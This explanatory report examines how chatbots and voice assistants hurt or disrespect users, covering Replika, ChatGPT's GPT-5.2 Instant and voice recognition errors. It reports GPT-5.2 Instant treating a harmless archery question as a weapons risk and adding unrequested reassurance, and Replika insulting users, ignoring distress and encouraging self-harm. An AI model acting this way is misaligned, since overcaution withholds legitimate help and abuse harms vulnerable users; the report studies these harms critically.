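The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026) counts the offensive language itself as harm to the user, without evidence of any further effect. Another entry, *Grok AI's Abusive Response on Social Media* (2025), lists psychological harm even though the user had started the quarrel. AI wrote the Yuanbao summary, and the OECD warns that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views. Even so, both entries use a broad idea of harm, closer to Alberts and colleagues' "negative experience" than to Feinberg's setback to an interest.

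### Abuse and disregard in Replika conversations

News reports cannot show which kinds of bad treatment are common. The largest collection of examples is in *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), presented at the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The researchers downloaded six years of posts from r/replika, a Reddit forum for users of the companion app, and extracted the text from 35,390 screenshots of conversations from 10,149 people.

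Two researchers read 2,000 excerpts and the accompanying posts, and developed a list of harmful behaviours. The language model GPT-4o then labelled the other 33,390 excerpts, using definitions and examples from that list. Each excerpt could have only one label. Zhang and colleagues found harmful behaviour in 10,314 excerpts, about 29% of the total.

| Category | Excerpts | Share of all excerpts | Example of the behaviour |
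|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 3,539 | 10.0% | Continuing sexual advances after a refusal |
| Relational transgression | 2,676 | 7.6% | Dismissing the user's feelings, or claiming to have cheated |
| False information | 1,931 | 5.5% | Calling the French Open a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 972 | 2.7% | Calling the user worthless |
| Self-inflicted harm | 772 | 2.2% | Encouraging drug use or self-harm |
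| Privacy violations | 424 | 1.2% | Implying that the app watches the user |

Verbal abuse, not counting the prejudiced opinions grouped with it, accounts for 658 excerpts, or 1.9% of the collection. In one, a user asked what Replika had learned about them, and it replied, "You're a failure." The reply is crueller than the same words from a stranger because the question invited a judgement based on everything the user had confided.

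Disregard, a type of relational transgression, was about twice as common, with 1,358 excerpts. One user said their daughter had been bullied, and Replika replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. Another wanted to talk about their feelings and received the reply "Nah, I'd rather not." The first reply is a covert harm because none of its words are offensive.

These percentages describe the exchanges people chose to post, not what Replika usually wrote. People are more likely to post a shocking or funny exchange than an ordinary one, and some users set out to produce shocking ones. In a popular challenge, users gave Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do, which must have raised the count for violence. But the collection could also miss some of the worst cases, because people who felt humiliated may have deleted the app without telling a forum of its fans.

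Posting bias is less of a concern when comparing disregard with abuse. People would probably share an insult more readily than an abrupt change of subject because it is more striking, yet disregard still appeared more often. The labels are a bigger source of uncertainty. On the 2,000 excerpts that humans also labelled, agreement between them and GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is acceptable for a broad picture, but many labels in subtle categories could still be wrong.

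The posts also end in March 2023, when Replika combined a language model with scripted dialogue. Its clumsy changes of subject may be little evidence of how newer systems behave if they follow a conversation better. Zhang and colleagues classified the app's behaviour but did not study how it affected people afterwards.

### What people say it did to them

Between July and September 2024, Chandra, Naik and colleagues surveyed 283 adults for *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024). They recruited nearly all of them through an online testing platform that screened for people in the United States who had experience of mental health problems and had felt worse after using a chatbot. After removing unusable answers, the researchers had 290 incidents from 279 people. About 70% of the incidents involved ChatGPT, and more than half arose when someone was seeking advice.

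The researchers grouped the answers into 19 kinds of AI behaviour and 21 kinds of psychological impact. They also listed 15 aspects of a person's situation that could make an impact worse, such as past trauma or a lack of close relationships. Some of the behaviours are informational failures, including misinformation and false confidence. Others concern manner:

- Emotional insensitivity, where a reply fails to take account of how the person feels.
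- Disrespect, such as the condescending tone that one participant noticed towards their Mormon faith.
- Too much negativity or too much cheerfulness. One person felt that an upbeat reply had brushed aside a problem with a friend.
- Humanlike replies that seem too intimate, or machinelike ones when someone needs understanding.

One participant sent the chatbot a photo and got unrequested suggestions for changing their appearance. Another said a reply felt "borderline offensive" and left them without support, "even support from a fictional AI agent".

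Participants said about half of the incidents had interfered with their daily activities. The effects lasted a few days in 34% of cases, a few weeks in 28%, and up to a year or more in 8%. These reports are some of the only evidence on lasting effects. The experiments on robots and ball games were too short to detect them.

The figures can't be used to estimate how often chatbots harm people, because everyone in the survey had already reported a bad experience. They also rely on people's own explanations of why they felt worse, sometimes given long after the event. Someone whose depression deepened over several weeks might blame a conversation that played only a small part. Chandra and colleagues note that mental health conditions sometimes made an experience worse even when the chatbot had done nothing harmful.

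The researchers also wrote short stories that combine several people's answers, to show how circumstances change the result. In two of them, a chatbot gives bad advice to someone in an emotional state. "John" is restless but coping, and he only stops trusting the chatbot. The chatbot tells "Leah", who struggles with her body image, to "regain discipline", and she becomes more vulnerable. The stories illustrate the researchers' argument, but they aren't separate evidence for it because they are composites.

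### GPT-5.2 Instant and unwanted reassurance

Chatbots can offend people by being cheerful or concerned when they don't need it. ChatGPT users complained about this in early 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, promising a warmer, more conversational tone, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025). GPT-5.2 Instant, the everyday version, began telling people that they were not broken and should take a breath. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* reports that users wrote on Reddit that they felt "infantilized" when it assumed they were panicking and they only wanted information. Some users cancelled their subscriptions.

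On March 3, 2026, OpenAI replaced the previous model with GPT-5.3 Instant. In its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the older model could seem overbearing and made "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It gave an example of each fault.

**An assumption about intent.** A user asked for help with trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 Instant agreed to explain the physics but declined to help with hitting a real target at long range, because this could make a weapon more effective. It offered safe alternatives, such as working with made-up numbers or helping with a story. It then asked whether the question was for a game, a story, physics study or real archery, and promised a "safe version" in any case.

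GPT-5.3 Instant said it could help and asked for the weight of the arrow, the strength of the bow, the distance and the wind. It also worked through an example. Both replies contained the standard formula for how far a projectile travels without air resistance:

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

R is the range, v is the launch speed, θ is the launch angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For an arrow launched at 91 metres per second and 45 degrees, GPT-5.3 Instant gave a range of about 845 metres without air resistance and between 200 and 350 metres with it.

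An archer could have put real numbers into the formula in the older reply as easily as the one in the newer reply. The older reply's caution therefore withheld very little from anyone who meant harm, while treating an archer as a suspect. The newer reply also included the question of whether the scenario was realistic or fictional, but in a list of details needed for the calculation. In the older reply, the question followed a warning about weapons, so it sounded like a check on the user's motives.

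A chatbot can insult people by assuming they have feelings they never expressed. When a user asked, "why can't i find love in san francisco", GPT-5.2 Instant began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." It later assured the user that none of its explanations meant they were unlovable. The user had not mentioned being broken or unlovable, and denying such things can suggest the idea to them.

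OpenAI's own example of the newer model, GPT-5.3 Instant, still contains some reassurance, although OpenAI says the model goes straight to the answer without it. The response opened by saying that many people struggle with dating in San Francisco, usually not because there is something wrong with them, and ended by calling the situation "Not a personal failure". The reassurance is now about people in general, which makes it easier to ignore.

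The newer reply also described what the user tends to want from relationships and mentioned that they were about to move to New York, though neither detail was in the question. If the model took these details from earlier conversations, some users would be pleased and others would find it creepy, like the participants in Alberts and colleagues' study who disliked systems that seemed to know too much. If the model invented them, that was a worse fault than an awkward opening.

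The older reply would deserve a different judgement if the person were in real distress. Someone who had just been rejected and wrote the same question late at night might have been glad to read that they weren't broken. The question is only eight words long, and nothing in it shows whether the person asking is distressed.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI said in its announcement that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks", and it published no figures for tone, such as how often either model told people to calm down or how many users felt judged before and after the change. The only evidence for improvement is a few examples that OpenAI chose and its statement that it had acted on users' feedback.

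In the company's accuracy tests on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, GPT-5.3 Instant produced 26.8% fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) than earlier models when it could search the web, and 19.7% fewer when it could not.

It also measured safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a score called "not_unsafe", the share of replies that contain nothing forbidden by company policy. OpenAI deliberately uses hard prompts for this test, so the scores do not describe normal use. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company later set the scores of four models side by side, including these:

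| Subject of the prompts | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.836 | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.921 | 0.959 | 0.925 | 0.934 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.904 | 0.827 |
| Gore | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703 |

The model that users found preachy had the best scores for self-harm and violent wrongdoing, which suggests that caution and lecturing may occur together. But it scored worse than its predecessor and its successor on hate and gore, so it was not simply the most cautious model. OpenAI considered the drop in the self-harm score between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 a real regression, but when it tested GPT-5.3 with actual users, it saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

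A score of this kind cannot show whether a reply is patronising. The archery answer would pass with or without the warning, because neither version contains forbidden content. A team that tracked only these scores could make each release of a model ruder than the last without seeing the scores fall.

### Where a lecturing tone might come from

OpenAI has partly accounted for the archery reply, describing it as an attempt to explain safety boundaries, but it gave no cause for the dating reply. The explanations that follow are inferences from how companies train and test these models.

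Chatbots learn partly from scores, and when the scoring penalises unsafe replies but not condescending ones, adding a warning doesn't lower the score. If a borderline answer passes more often with a disclaimer, training will favour disclaimers, even on questions that don't need one. In late 2025, OpenAI added tests for mental health and emotional reliance to the checks it runs before releasing a model. These tests cover serious dangers, such as a chatbot encouraging a delusion. A model that learns to calm people in such conversations may also try to calm them in ordinary ones.

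A simple calculation shows how a well-meant rule could lead to this. Let p be the chance that a user is distressed, B the good that calming words do a distressed person, and C the annoyance they cause a calm one. Using them does more good than harm on average if

p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of calming a distressed person is 49 times as large as the annoyance to someone who is already calm, the model should offer calming words whenever the chance of distress is above 2%. If the chance is 3%, 97 of every 100 people who read "take a breath" would have been calm already. If training gives annoyance no weight, the model should try to calm everybody.

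The calculation uses invented numbers and leaves out a better option, which is to answer the question plainly and respond to any distress the person shows. It also leaves out the cumulative harm to a user who gets the same unwanted advice every day.

The dating reply could instead result from training for friendliness. OpenAI had already made GPT-5.1 Instant "warmer by default", and GPT-5.2 was supposed to be warmer still. "You're not broken" sounds like something a sympathetic friend might say, and it has little to do with preventing dangerous answers. The archery reply is easier to explain by caution. If the two faults have separate causes, reducing refusals would not remove the therapeutic tone, nor would reducing warmth make the model less suspicious of users. To test this, OpenAI would have to build versions of the same model with and without each kind of training and count the unwanted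 phrases in their replies.

### Tone in later models

OpenAI has adjusted the manner of its everyday models many times. In January 2026, it changed GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to adapt better to context, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*. In February, it promised that the model would be "more measured and grounded in tone". OpenAI still replaced the model in March, which suggests that the problem was hard to fix with small corrections.

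In May, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant with what its *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) calls "a more natural conversational tone". 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here* reports that the company revised the model a few weeks later to make it easier to read and less reliant on bullet points, then revised it again. Android Authority describes an update meant to make it "more fun to talk to", a phrase that gives users little idea of what to expect and can't be checked against a measurement.

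By the summer, people were complaining instead that ChatGPT had suddenly started swearing and using youth slang in ordinary conversations, without provocation. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) and TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* covered these complaints. The change coincided with GPT-5.6 Luna becoming the default model for free users, but OpenAI had not confirmed a connection.

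ChatGPT's swearing was casual, unlike Yuanbao's hostile abuse. It is closer to the pet names and emojis that survey respondents disliked from companies, because it assumes a familiarity that the user may not feel. A few months earlier, people had made nearly the opposite complaint about GPT-5.2 Instant, which sounded to them like a therapist they had not asked for. Users can change settings such as warmth, but many will never look for them.

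In October, OpenAI replaced the models in ChatGPT's ordinary chats with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The entry on the change in its *ChatGPT release notes* is about visual and interactive answers and doesn't mention tone.

### The wording of a refusal

When a chatbot refuses a request, it disappoints people however it words the refusal, but some refusals also imply something about the person. One participant in the survey by Chandra and colleagues asked for ways to reduce anxiety and became more anxious when the chatbot declined without properly explaining why or acknowledging the problem. Other participants had their questions flagged as abuse of the service. In another of the composite stories, "Jane", who has a history of addiction and depression, feels that a refusal has taken away her individuality.

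Joel Wester and colleagues' experiments in *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (2024) compared several styles of chatbot refusal. Participants found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating and least appropriate. They generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else the chatbot could do.

Mingqian Zheng and colleagues, in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), asked 480 people to rate replies to requests that a chatbot might consider dangerous. They preferred partial help, in which the chatbot gave general information but left out actionable details. Partial help reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. People's reasons for asking made almost no difference to how they felt about the reply.

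GPT-5.2 Instant's answer about archery was partial help of this sort. It explained the physics, withheld calculations for a real target and suggested alternatives, yet OpenAI used it as an example of what had gone wrong. This is consistent with the experiments, because partial help can be better than a flat refusal and still worse than a full answer to a harmless question. The order may also matter. The answer began with suspicion before explaining the physics, so a reader might feel accused before getting any help.

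Neither experiment focused on whether people felt judged. Frustration is a related measure, but a refusal can frustrate someone without implying that they have bad intentions. A more direct test would vary whether the refusal mentions the user's possible motives, keep the amount of help the same, and ask people what they think the reply implied about them.

### Replies to people in distress

Caution is easier to defend when someone may be in danger. In one Replika excerpt collected by Zhang and colleagues, a user mentioned a plan to die the next day, and Replika advised them to be mindful and do their best. A standard message with a crisis line number would have been impersonal, but far better.

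Such a message can still feel like a dismissal, because a person who has finally described something painful may read the phone number as a sign that the conversation is over. In a 2024 study titled *"It happened to be the perfect thing"*, Steven Siddals and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health. Many described the chatbot as an emotional refuge, and some felt rejected when its safety guardrails interrupted them at a vulnerable moment. The interviewees also wanted better guardrails, so their objection was to how the chatbot intervened.

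People with experience of mental health problems also told Chandra and colleagues that chatbots should detect sensitive situations and direct people to other support. Seven members of an advisory board attended three one-hour online workshops, where they discussed a fictional user called Alex whose story could develop in several ways. One thought a chatbot should decline to give medical advice at all. The group saw a polite withdrawal as useful because the person then learns that a chatbot is the wrong place to look for help.

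They cared about the order of the chatbot's response. It should first acknowledge the person's feelings, then ask questions before assuming what they need, and then be clear about its limits and suggest other help. The services it suggests should be in the person's own region, and it should take into account how hard they are to reach. Until other help is available, the chatbot could keep listening and reflect back what the person has said. Giving only a phone number in the first reply would skip most of these steps.

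Seven people cannot represent everyone who turns to a chatbot in a crisis, and these seven were commenting on a story rather than their own emergency. Their advice shows that some people want redirection, but not how many would find it helpful during a crisis.

A model can sound less preachy and still send people elsewhere without asking enough about them. GPT-5.3 Instant did 10.1 percentage points worse than GPT-5.2 Instant at asking about a person's situation before referring them elsewhere, according to the OpenAI system card. The test covered health conversations in general, so it doesn't show what happens in a crisis.

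Companies can also move a conversation to a different model. In September 2025, OpenAI began to route some messages that seemed to show acute distress to a slower model that reasons before it answers. Some users objected that ChatGPT had switched models mid-conversation without telling them. One workshop participant wanted only a model built and studied for mental health to handle such conversations, and might have welcomed the principle. But the survey and workshops took place a year before the change, so they provide no evidence of how people felt when it happened to them.

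A more careful reply could justify an abrupt change of voice when a user is in danger. But if the user was only describing a sad film, the switch would be the same mistake as telling her to "take a breath", and it might hurt more because a familiar voice would disappear just as she mentioned a feeling. Telling users about the switch would at least explain it, but the wording would need care. Telling a calm user that the system had detected distress would imply that she seemed unstable. Saying that another model was answering would avoid that implication.

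## Are some people hurt more than others?

If a chatbot said it had detected distress, most calm users might only be puzzled, but a woman whose family has often called her unstable could hear the same accusation again. The best evidence that a message can hurt some people more than others comes from studies of voice assistants, in which researchers exposed people from different groups to the same errors and measured how they felt afterwards.

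Suppose a smart speaker tells two people that it didn't understand their questions about the weather. One blames the microphone. The other has spent years repeating herself to teachers and colleagues who criticized her speech, so the reply may remind her of that criticism.

### Microaggressions and stereotype threat

A microaggression is a brief everyday slight, intended or not, that conveys a negative message about a person's group. The psychologist Derald Wing Sue, whose definition much of this research uses, argues that people often don't notice when they commit these slights. A common example is asking someone to repeat herself. The request is reasonable on its own, but if white people often make it to speakers of African American English, it can suggest that something is wrong with how they talk.

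Stereotype threat, the psychological threat a person feels when a negative stereotype about her group could apply to her, helps to explain why this hurts. Here, the stereotype is that people who talk as she does are less intelligent or communicate badly. She can feel the threat without believing the stereotype, as long as she knows that others believe it. Psychologists have linked stereotype threat to anxiety, lower self-esteem and a greater focus on oneself. A white man with a mainstream accent can be misunderstood just as badly without any such stereotype coming to mind.

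The speaker's identity can also affect how offensive a slight seems. In Hayes, Carter and Sbrocco's *Is It Because I'm Black?*, African American participants watched a video in which an experimenter slighted a Black person. They found the exchange more offensive when the experimenter was white or Hispanic than when the experimenter was Black. People tend to hear the usual default voice of a voice assistant as a white woman's. But the study used human actors, so it doesn't show that a different voice would make an assistant's errors less hurtful.

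### An experiment with identical errors

Wenzel et al. (2023) tested these ideas in *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* They recruited 54 Black and 54 white adults through classified advertisements in five American cities. Each participant joined a video call to try what they believed was a new, market-ready voice assistant, but a researcher was playing scripted replies in a computer-generated voice.

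Everyone made the same 14 requests, three of them for practice. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an assistant that made either one error (7.1%) or five (35.7%). The five-error assistant failed to understand three requests, played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's, and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30.

The higher rate came from earlier research in which speech recognition systems got about 35% of Black speakers' words wrong. The share of words misheard can differ from the share of requests that fail, because an assistant can mishear "please" and still play the right song, or mishear only the singer's name and play the wrong one. The experiment may therefore have exaggerated or understated what Black users usually experienced.

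Participants then rated the assistant and completed questionnaires about their mood, self-consciousness, self-esteem and how they valued their own social groups. Black participants who had encountered five errors were more self-conscious than those who had encountered one, and reported less positive emotion, lower self-esteem and a lower opinion of their own groups. The number of errors made little difference to white participants on most measures. Their self-esteem did appear to suffer, but less than Black participants' did.

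People's ratings of the assistant show how large one of these differences is. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings varied.

| | One error | Five errors | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 5.30 (0.48) | 4.46 (1.14) | t(52) = 3.51, p < 0.01 |
| White participants | 4.77 (0.94) | 5.06 (0.68) | t(52) = 1.30, p = 0.20 |

Dividing the difference between the Black participants' averages by their typical spread gives the effect size:

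d = (5.30 − 4.46) / √((0.48² + 1.14²) / 2) = 0.84 / 0.87 ≈ 0.96

Psychologists usually call an effect above 0.8 large. But with about 27 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.5. White participants rated the assistant that made more errors slightly higher, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The standard deviation of Black participants' ratings was more than twice as large after five errors as after one, so some of them probably minded the errors far more than others. A low rating may also reflect annoyance with a bad product. The results for self-esteem and self-consciousness are better evidence of hurt, because they concern how people saw themselves.

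### What the experiment leaves open

Because the number of errors was assigned at random, the experiment provides good evidence that errors caused the changes among Black participants. It provides weaker evidence about why the two racial groups differed. For example, Black participants may already have had more trouble with voice assistants at home, making five more errors harder to bear. That would be a cumulative harm, but stereotype threat wouldn't be needed to explain it.

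The participants were also young, averaging 25.7 years old, and all of them used voice technology at least several times a week. People who had given up on voice assistants because of errors could not take part, so the study may have missed those who were hurt most. Each person attended one session and described their feelings immediately afterwards. Lower self-esteem could fade within an hour, or become lasting if the same thing happened every day. Wenzel et al. began a follow-up study of people using assistants in their own lives to investigate this.

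### Diaries and surveys

In an earlier two-week diary study, *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) collected videos and written answers from 30 African American users of voice technology. When errors occurred, 23 people felt frustrated, 15 felt angry and 10 felt anxious. One participant's phone called the wrong person, which led to an awkward conversation.

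Twenty-eight of the 30 people had changed how they spoke so that a device would understand them. Twenty said this bothered them, and five felt self-conscious. An error count would not reflect these feelings, because the device may make no errors once its user has stopped speaking naturally.

The researchers chose people who had experienced errors and believed the errors were due to the way they spoke, so the percentages can't be applied to Black users in general. Even in this group, only six people said their race came to mind when an error occurred, and six mentioned their region or location. This gives limited support to the idea that errors hurt by bringing racial stereotypes to mind, although people may feel judged for their speech without thinking explicitly about race.

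A larger and more recent survey included other groups. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) analysed answers from 215 people in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. The participants included speakers of African American, Caribbean Hispanic, French Creole and Native American varieties of English. About 54% reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion, and 27% felt self-conscious about their speech. Half said that they stopped using the technology when it failed, though some may have meant that they stopped only for the moment.

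Many participants blamed themselves even though they knew the technology was at fault. A Navajo speaker in Tucson said their first thought was always to ask what they were doing wrong, then added that it was "really not your fault". Someone in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." These accounts are consistent with the lower self-esteem in the experiment. But the survey had no comparison group of mainstream English speakers, some of whom presumably also feel foolish when a device misunderstands them.

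### Are the errors still unequal?

Black users may be hurt more by each error, and they also encounter more errors. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of speech recognition by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaces, D is the number it leaves out, I is the number it adds, and N is the number of words the person said. The 35% figure behind the experiment comes from a 2020 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, who tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

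Those systems are now out of date, as are the four commercial systems in Scott, Liang and colleagues' *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025), which the researchers tested in 2022 with only four speakers from each ethnic group. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues' *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) is a better guide to recent technology. It compared nine models that anyone can download. Part of the study used recordings of Americans reading the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary could not explain those results.

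| Test | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues, average of five systems, 2020 | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Scott and colleagues, average of four systems, tested in 2022 | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 1.3 |
| Ginjala and colleagues, most accurate of nine models, 2026 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

These tests used different kinds of speech, so their results don't show a trend. Still, the most accurate model in 2026 made far fewer errors for both groups than the 2020 systems did, but its error rate was three times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. All nine models had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group.

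The gap measures how many extra errors a Black user must put up with, while the ratio may affect how obvious it is that the device works better for other people. One participant in Liang and Wassink's survey asked, "why am I the only one struggling with this". If errors become rare for everyone else, the people who still get them may be more likely to take them personally.

OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper-large-v3 had similar error rates for Black and white speakers, at 10.2% and 9.4%, but its rate for people with Indian accents was 19%. About half of the errors for people with Indian accents involved adding words. The model transcribed a suggestion to grow sea monkeys as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Errors like this can make users appear to have said things they didn't say.

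Short requests can be especially difficult for speech recognition. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft on spoken American street names. On average, the models got 44% of the names wrong. The resulting errors in routing distance were twice as large for people whose primary language was not English. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) describes the gaps between standard and minority varieties of English as enduring.

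### Talking down to older and disabled people

Older and disabled people can have the opposite problem, when a speaker tries too hard to be understood. One form, which researchers call "elderspeak", can include a slow, singsong voice, very short sentences and pet names such as "sweetie".

The best evidence about the effects of elderspeak, the baby talk some people use with older adults, comes from human speakers. Kristine Williams and colleagues (2009) studied recordings of staff caring for 20 nursing-home residents with dementia. The probability that a resident would resist care was 0.55 after elderspeak and 0.26 after normal talk. The study was observational, so staff may have been more likely to use elderspeak with someone who was already upset.

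In an experiment on elderspeak by Susan Kemper and Tamara Harden (1999), older adults followed instructions better when speakers used simpler grammar and explained more. Shorter sentences, a slower pace and a higher pitch didn't help. A voice assistant could therefore be clear without sounding as if it were talking to a child.

There is little evidence about machines, and most of it is testimony, such as the shopper's account of a self-checkout that addressed her as if she were hard of hearing. Cureton's examples concern how people talk to disabled adults, and the Alzheimer's annotation guide records what researchers considered impolite, not how patients felt. None of this measures how a patronising machine affects someone who often hears the same tone from carers.

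### The wrong name

Using a person's former name can hurt them even when it matches the company's records. The trans participant whose banking app used their legal name complained of this. Most customers would find such a greeting merely formal, but to a trans customer it can suggest that the bank doesn't accept who they are, and it could reveal that they are trans to anyone who sees the screen.

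This evidence is one person's testimony. Research on how people use names suggests the issue can be serious. In a 2018 survey of 129 transgender young people, Stephen Russell and colleagues found less depression and less suicidal thinking among those who could use their chosen name in more places, such as home and school. Supportive families might explain part of this result, and the survey wasn't about software. Calling trans people by their former names in an experiment would be hard to justify ethically, so researchers may have to keep relying on testimony and surveys.

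Voice assistants can also fail to recognise names. A Gulf Coast participant in Liang and Wassink's survey said that Siri called the wrong person when asked for friends whose names had Black cultural roots. A misdialled call is a nuisance for someone with a common English name, but for this participant it was one of several signs that the system didn't recognise their culture.

### Six harms that follow from errors

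Wenzel and Kaufman (2024), in *Designing for Harm Reduction*, studied what happens after a voice assistant misunderstands someone. They interviewed 16 people in Pittsburgh who had all had bad experiences with an assistant. Most spoke several languages. Participants told a story about a frustrating experience, drew their assistant as a person, and wrote it a love letter or a break-up letter. The researchers identified six kinds of harm.

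| Harm | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Relational harm | A family blamed a grandmother when Siri called the wrong people |
| Loss of service or benefit | A man went back to a paper journal after his assistant entered meetings incorrectly |
| Increased labour | A woman asked why she had to "bend over backwards" to make her assistant understand her |
| Identity and cultural harm | The same woman had to mispronounce her relatives' names |
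| Physical endangerment | A driver didn't know where to go because the assistant couldn't understand the request |
| Emotional harm | Failed dictation made it even harder for a man to text people bad news |

Not all of these are social-interactional harms. A missed meeting, for example, comes from a wrong calendar entry. But a technical error can also lead people to mistreat one another. When Siri made errors, the grandmother's relatives told her that she wasn't saying the commands properly, and only discovered on a visit that she had been right.

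These interviews show how such harms can happen, but 16 people are too few to estimate how common each harm is. The participants had also been selected for their bad experiences.

### Can an assistant repair the damage?

Wenzel and Kaufman also asked participants to write messages they would like to hear after an error, including messages of warmth or affirmation. When participants could write anything, most asked for a more useful assistant, such as one that understood context. Drawing on the workshops and psychological research, Wenzel and Kaufman recommend that an assistant direct blame away from the user, show cultural sensitivity and occasionally affirm the user's identity.

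They did not test whether these messages make people feel better. Some earlier experiments are encouraging, but they measured how people judged the assistant, and a user could like an assistant more after it apologised and still feel ashamed of her accent. Andrea Cuadra and colleagues (2021) found that people responded more positively when an assistant admitted that it seemed to have made a mistake and tried to fix it than when it said, "Sorry, I didn't get that." Another experiment found that assistants seemed more intelligent and likeable if they accepted blame and apologised sincerely.

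Affirmation could also backfire. An assistant would need data showing that a user was Black, or would have to infer it, before telling her that it often misunderstands Black speakers. If it inferred this from her voice, the apology might offend her more than the error did. Praise for her identity could sound like the faked care that people disliked in notifications. The psychological research that Wenzel and Kaufman cite suggests that support works better when it is subtle and doesn't portray the person as weak. A plain "I got that wrong" after every error would take the blame off the user without requiring any guesses about her.

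Alberts and colleagues' warning about apologising without learning applies here too. One participant complained that her assistant, unlike people, repeats its mistakes after she corrects it. Better speech recognition would help more than apologies, and it sometimes takes little extra training data. Zhou and colleagues trained models on fewer than 1,000 artificial recordings of street names, which improved accuracy by nearly 60% relative to the original models for people whose primary language was not English.

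### The average user or the most affected?

A company that looks only at average satisfaction could miss this harm entirely. For example, suppose 13% of an assistant's users are Black, which is roughly their share of the US population, and the rest are white. If everyone reacted like the participants in the experiment by Wenzel et al., the average ratings would be:

- with one error: 0.13 × 5.30 + 0.87 × 4.77 = 4.84
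- with five errors: 0.13 × 4.46 + 0.87 × 5.06 = 4.98

The worse assistant would get the better score, partly because white participants rated it slightly higher, probably by chance. But even if their ratings had stayed the same, the average would have fallen by only 0.11 points, which a product team could easily overlook.

Judging a design by its most affected users would reveal the problem. This approach also fits the idea of recognition respect, which is owed to everyone equally, so satisfying many customers can't make up for treating a few as less important. The people most affected may also be the least able to switch to an alternative, if they rely on a voice assistant because they can't easily use a screen.

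This standard also has problems. The most affected user might be one person with a very unusual reaction, and a change that helps one group can bother another. For instance, non-native English speakers appreciate an assistant that waits longer for them to finish, but native speakers find long pauses disruptive. Small groups are also hard to measure reliably. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 44% of participants in Tucson felt self-conscious about their speech, compared with 17% in Atlanta, but the Tucson figure is based on only 25 people.

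Aiming for equal results can also mislead. The oldest type of model that Ginjala and colleagues tested had the smallest relative gap between ethnic groups, but only because it worked badly for everyone. It got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong. They recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as the relative gap.

A sensible approach would be to set a minimum standard that a system must meet for every group large enough to test, and only then compare averages. When groups need different things, a setting can often satisfy both, such as one that lets users choose how long the assistant waits. Many of the changes these users want, including more accurate recognition and a field for a preferred name, would not make the system worse for anyone else.

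## How can feeling disrespected by a system be measured?

A company can hold its assistant to a minimum standard for every group of users only if it can measure how the assistant treats each group. This requires several measures, which may give different results. A reminder that doesn't bother most people could upset a few for weeks, and a remark that outside readers consider rude might not offend anyone who received it.

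| What to measure | How | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | People or software label transcripts | Whether anyone minded |
| How the person took it | Questionnaires, diaries and interviews | Whether the system did anything wrong |
| How long the effect lasted | The same questions again, days or months later | What else happened to the person in between |
| How common it is | Labels on a random sample of all exchanges | How badly any one exchange hurt |

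### Questionnaires, diaries and behaviour

In 2001, the management researcher Jason Colquitt published a well-known four-item workplace scale of interpersonal justice, the respect people receive from someone with authority over them. Employees rate the extent to which that person has treated them politely, with dignity and with respect, and has avoided improper remarks. Researchers could ask the same questions about a chatbot, but they would have to test the new version, because "dignity" may mean little to someone rating a device such as a pill dispenser.

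Some chatbot studies use simpler questions. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) rated the statement "The chatbot treated me with respect" on a seven-point scale. The questionnaire in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) covers whether a chatbot respects the user's viewpoints and avoids biased assumptions about gender. Low scores on such items show that people disapprove of how a system treats users, but not that they are worse off as a result.

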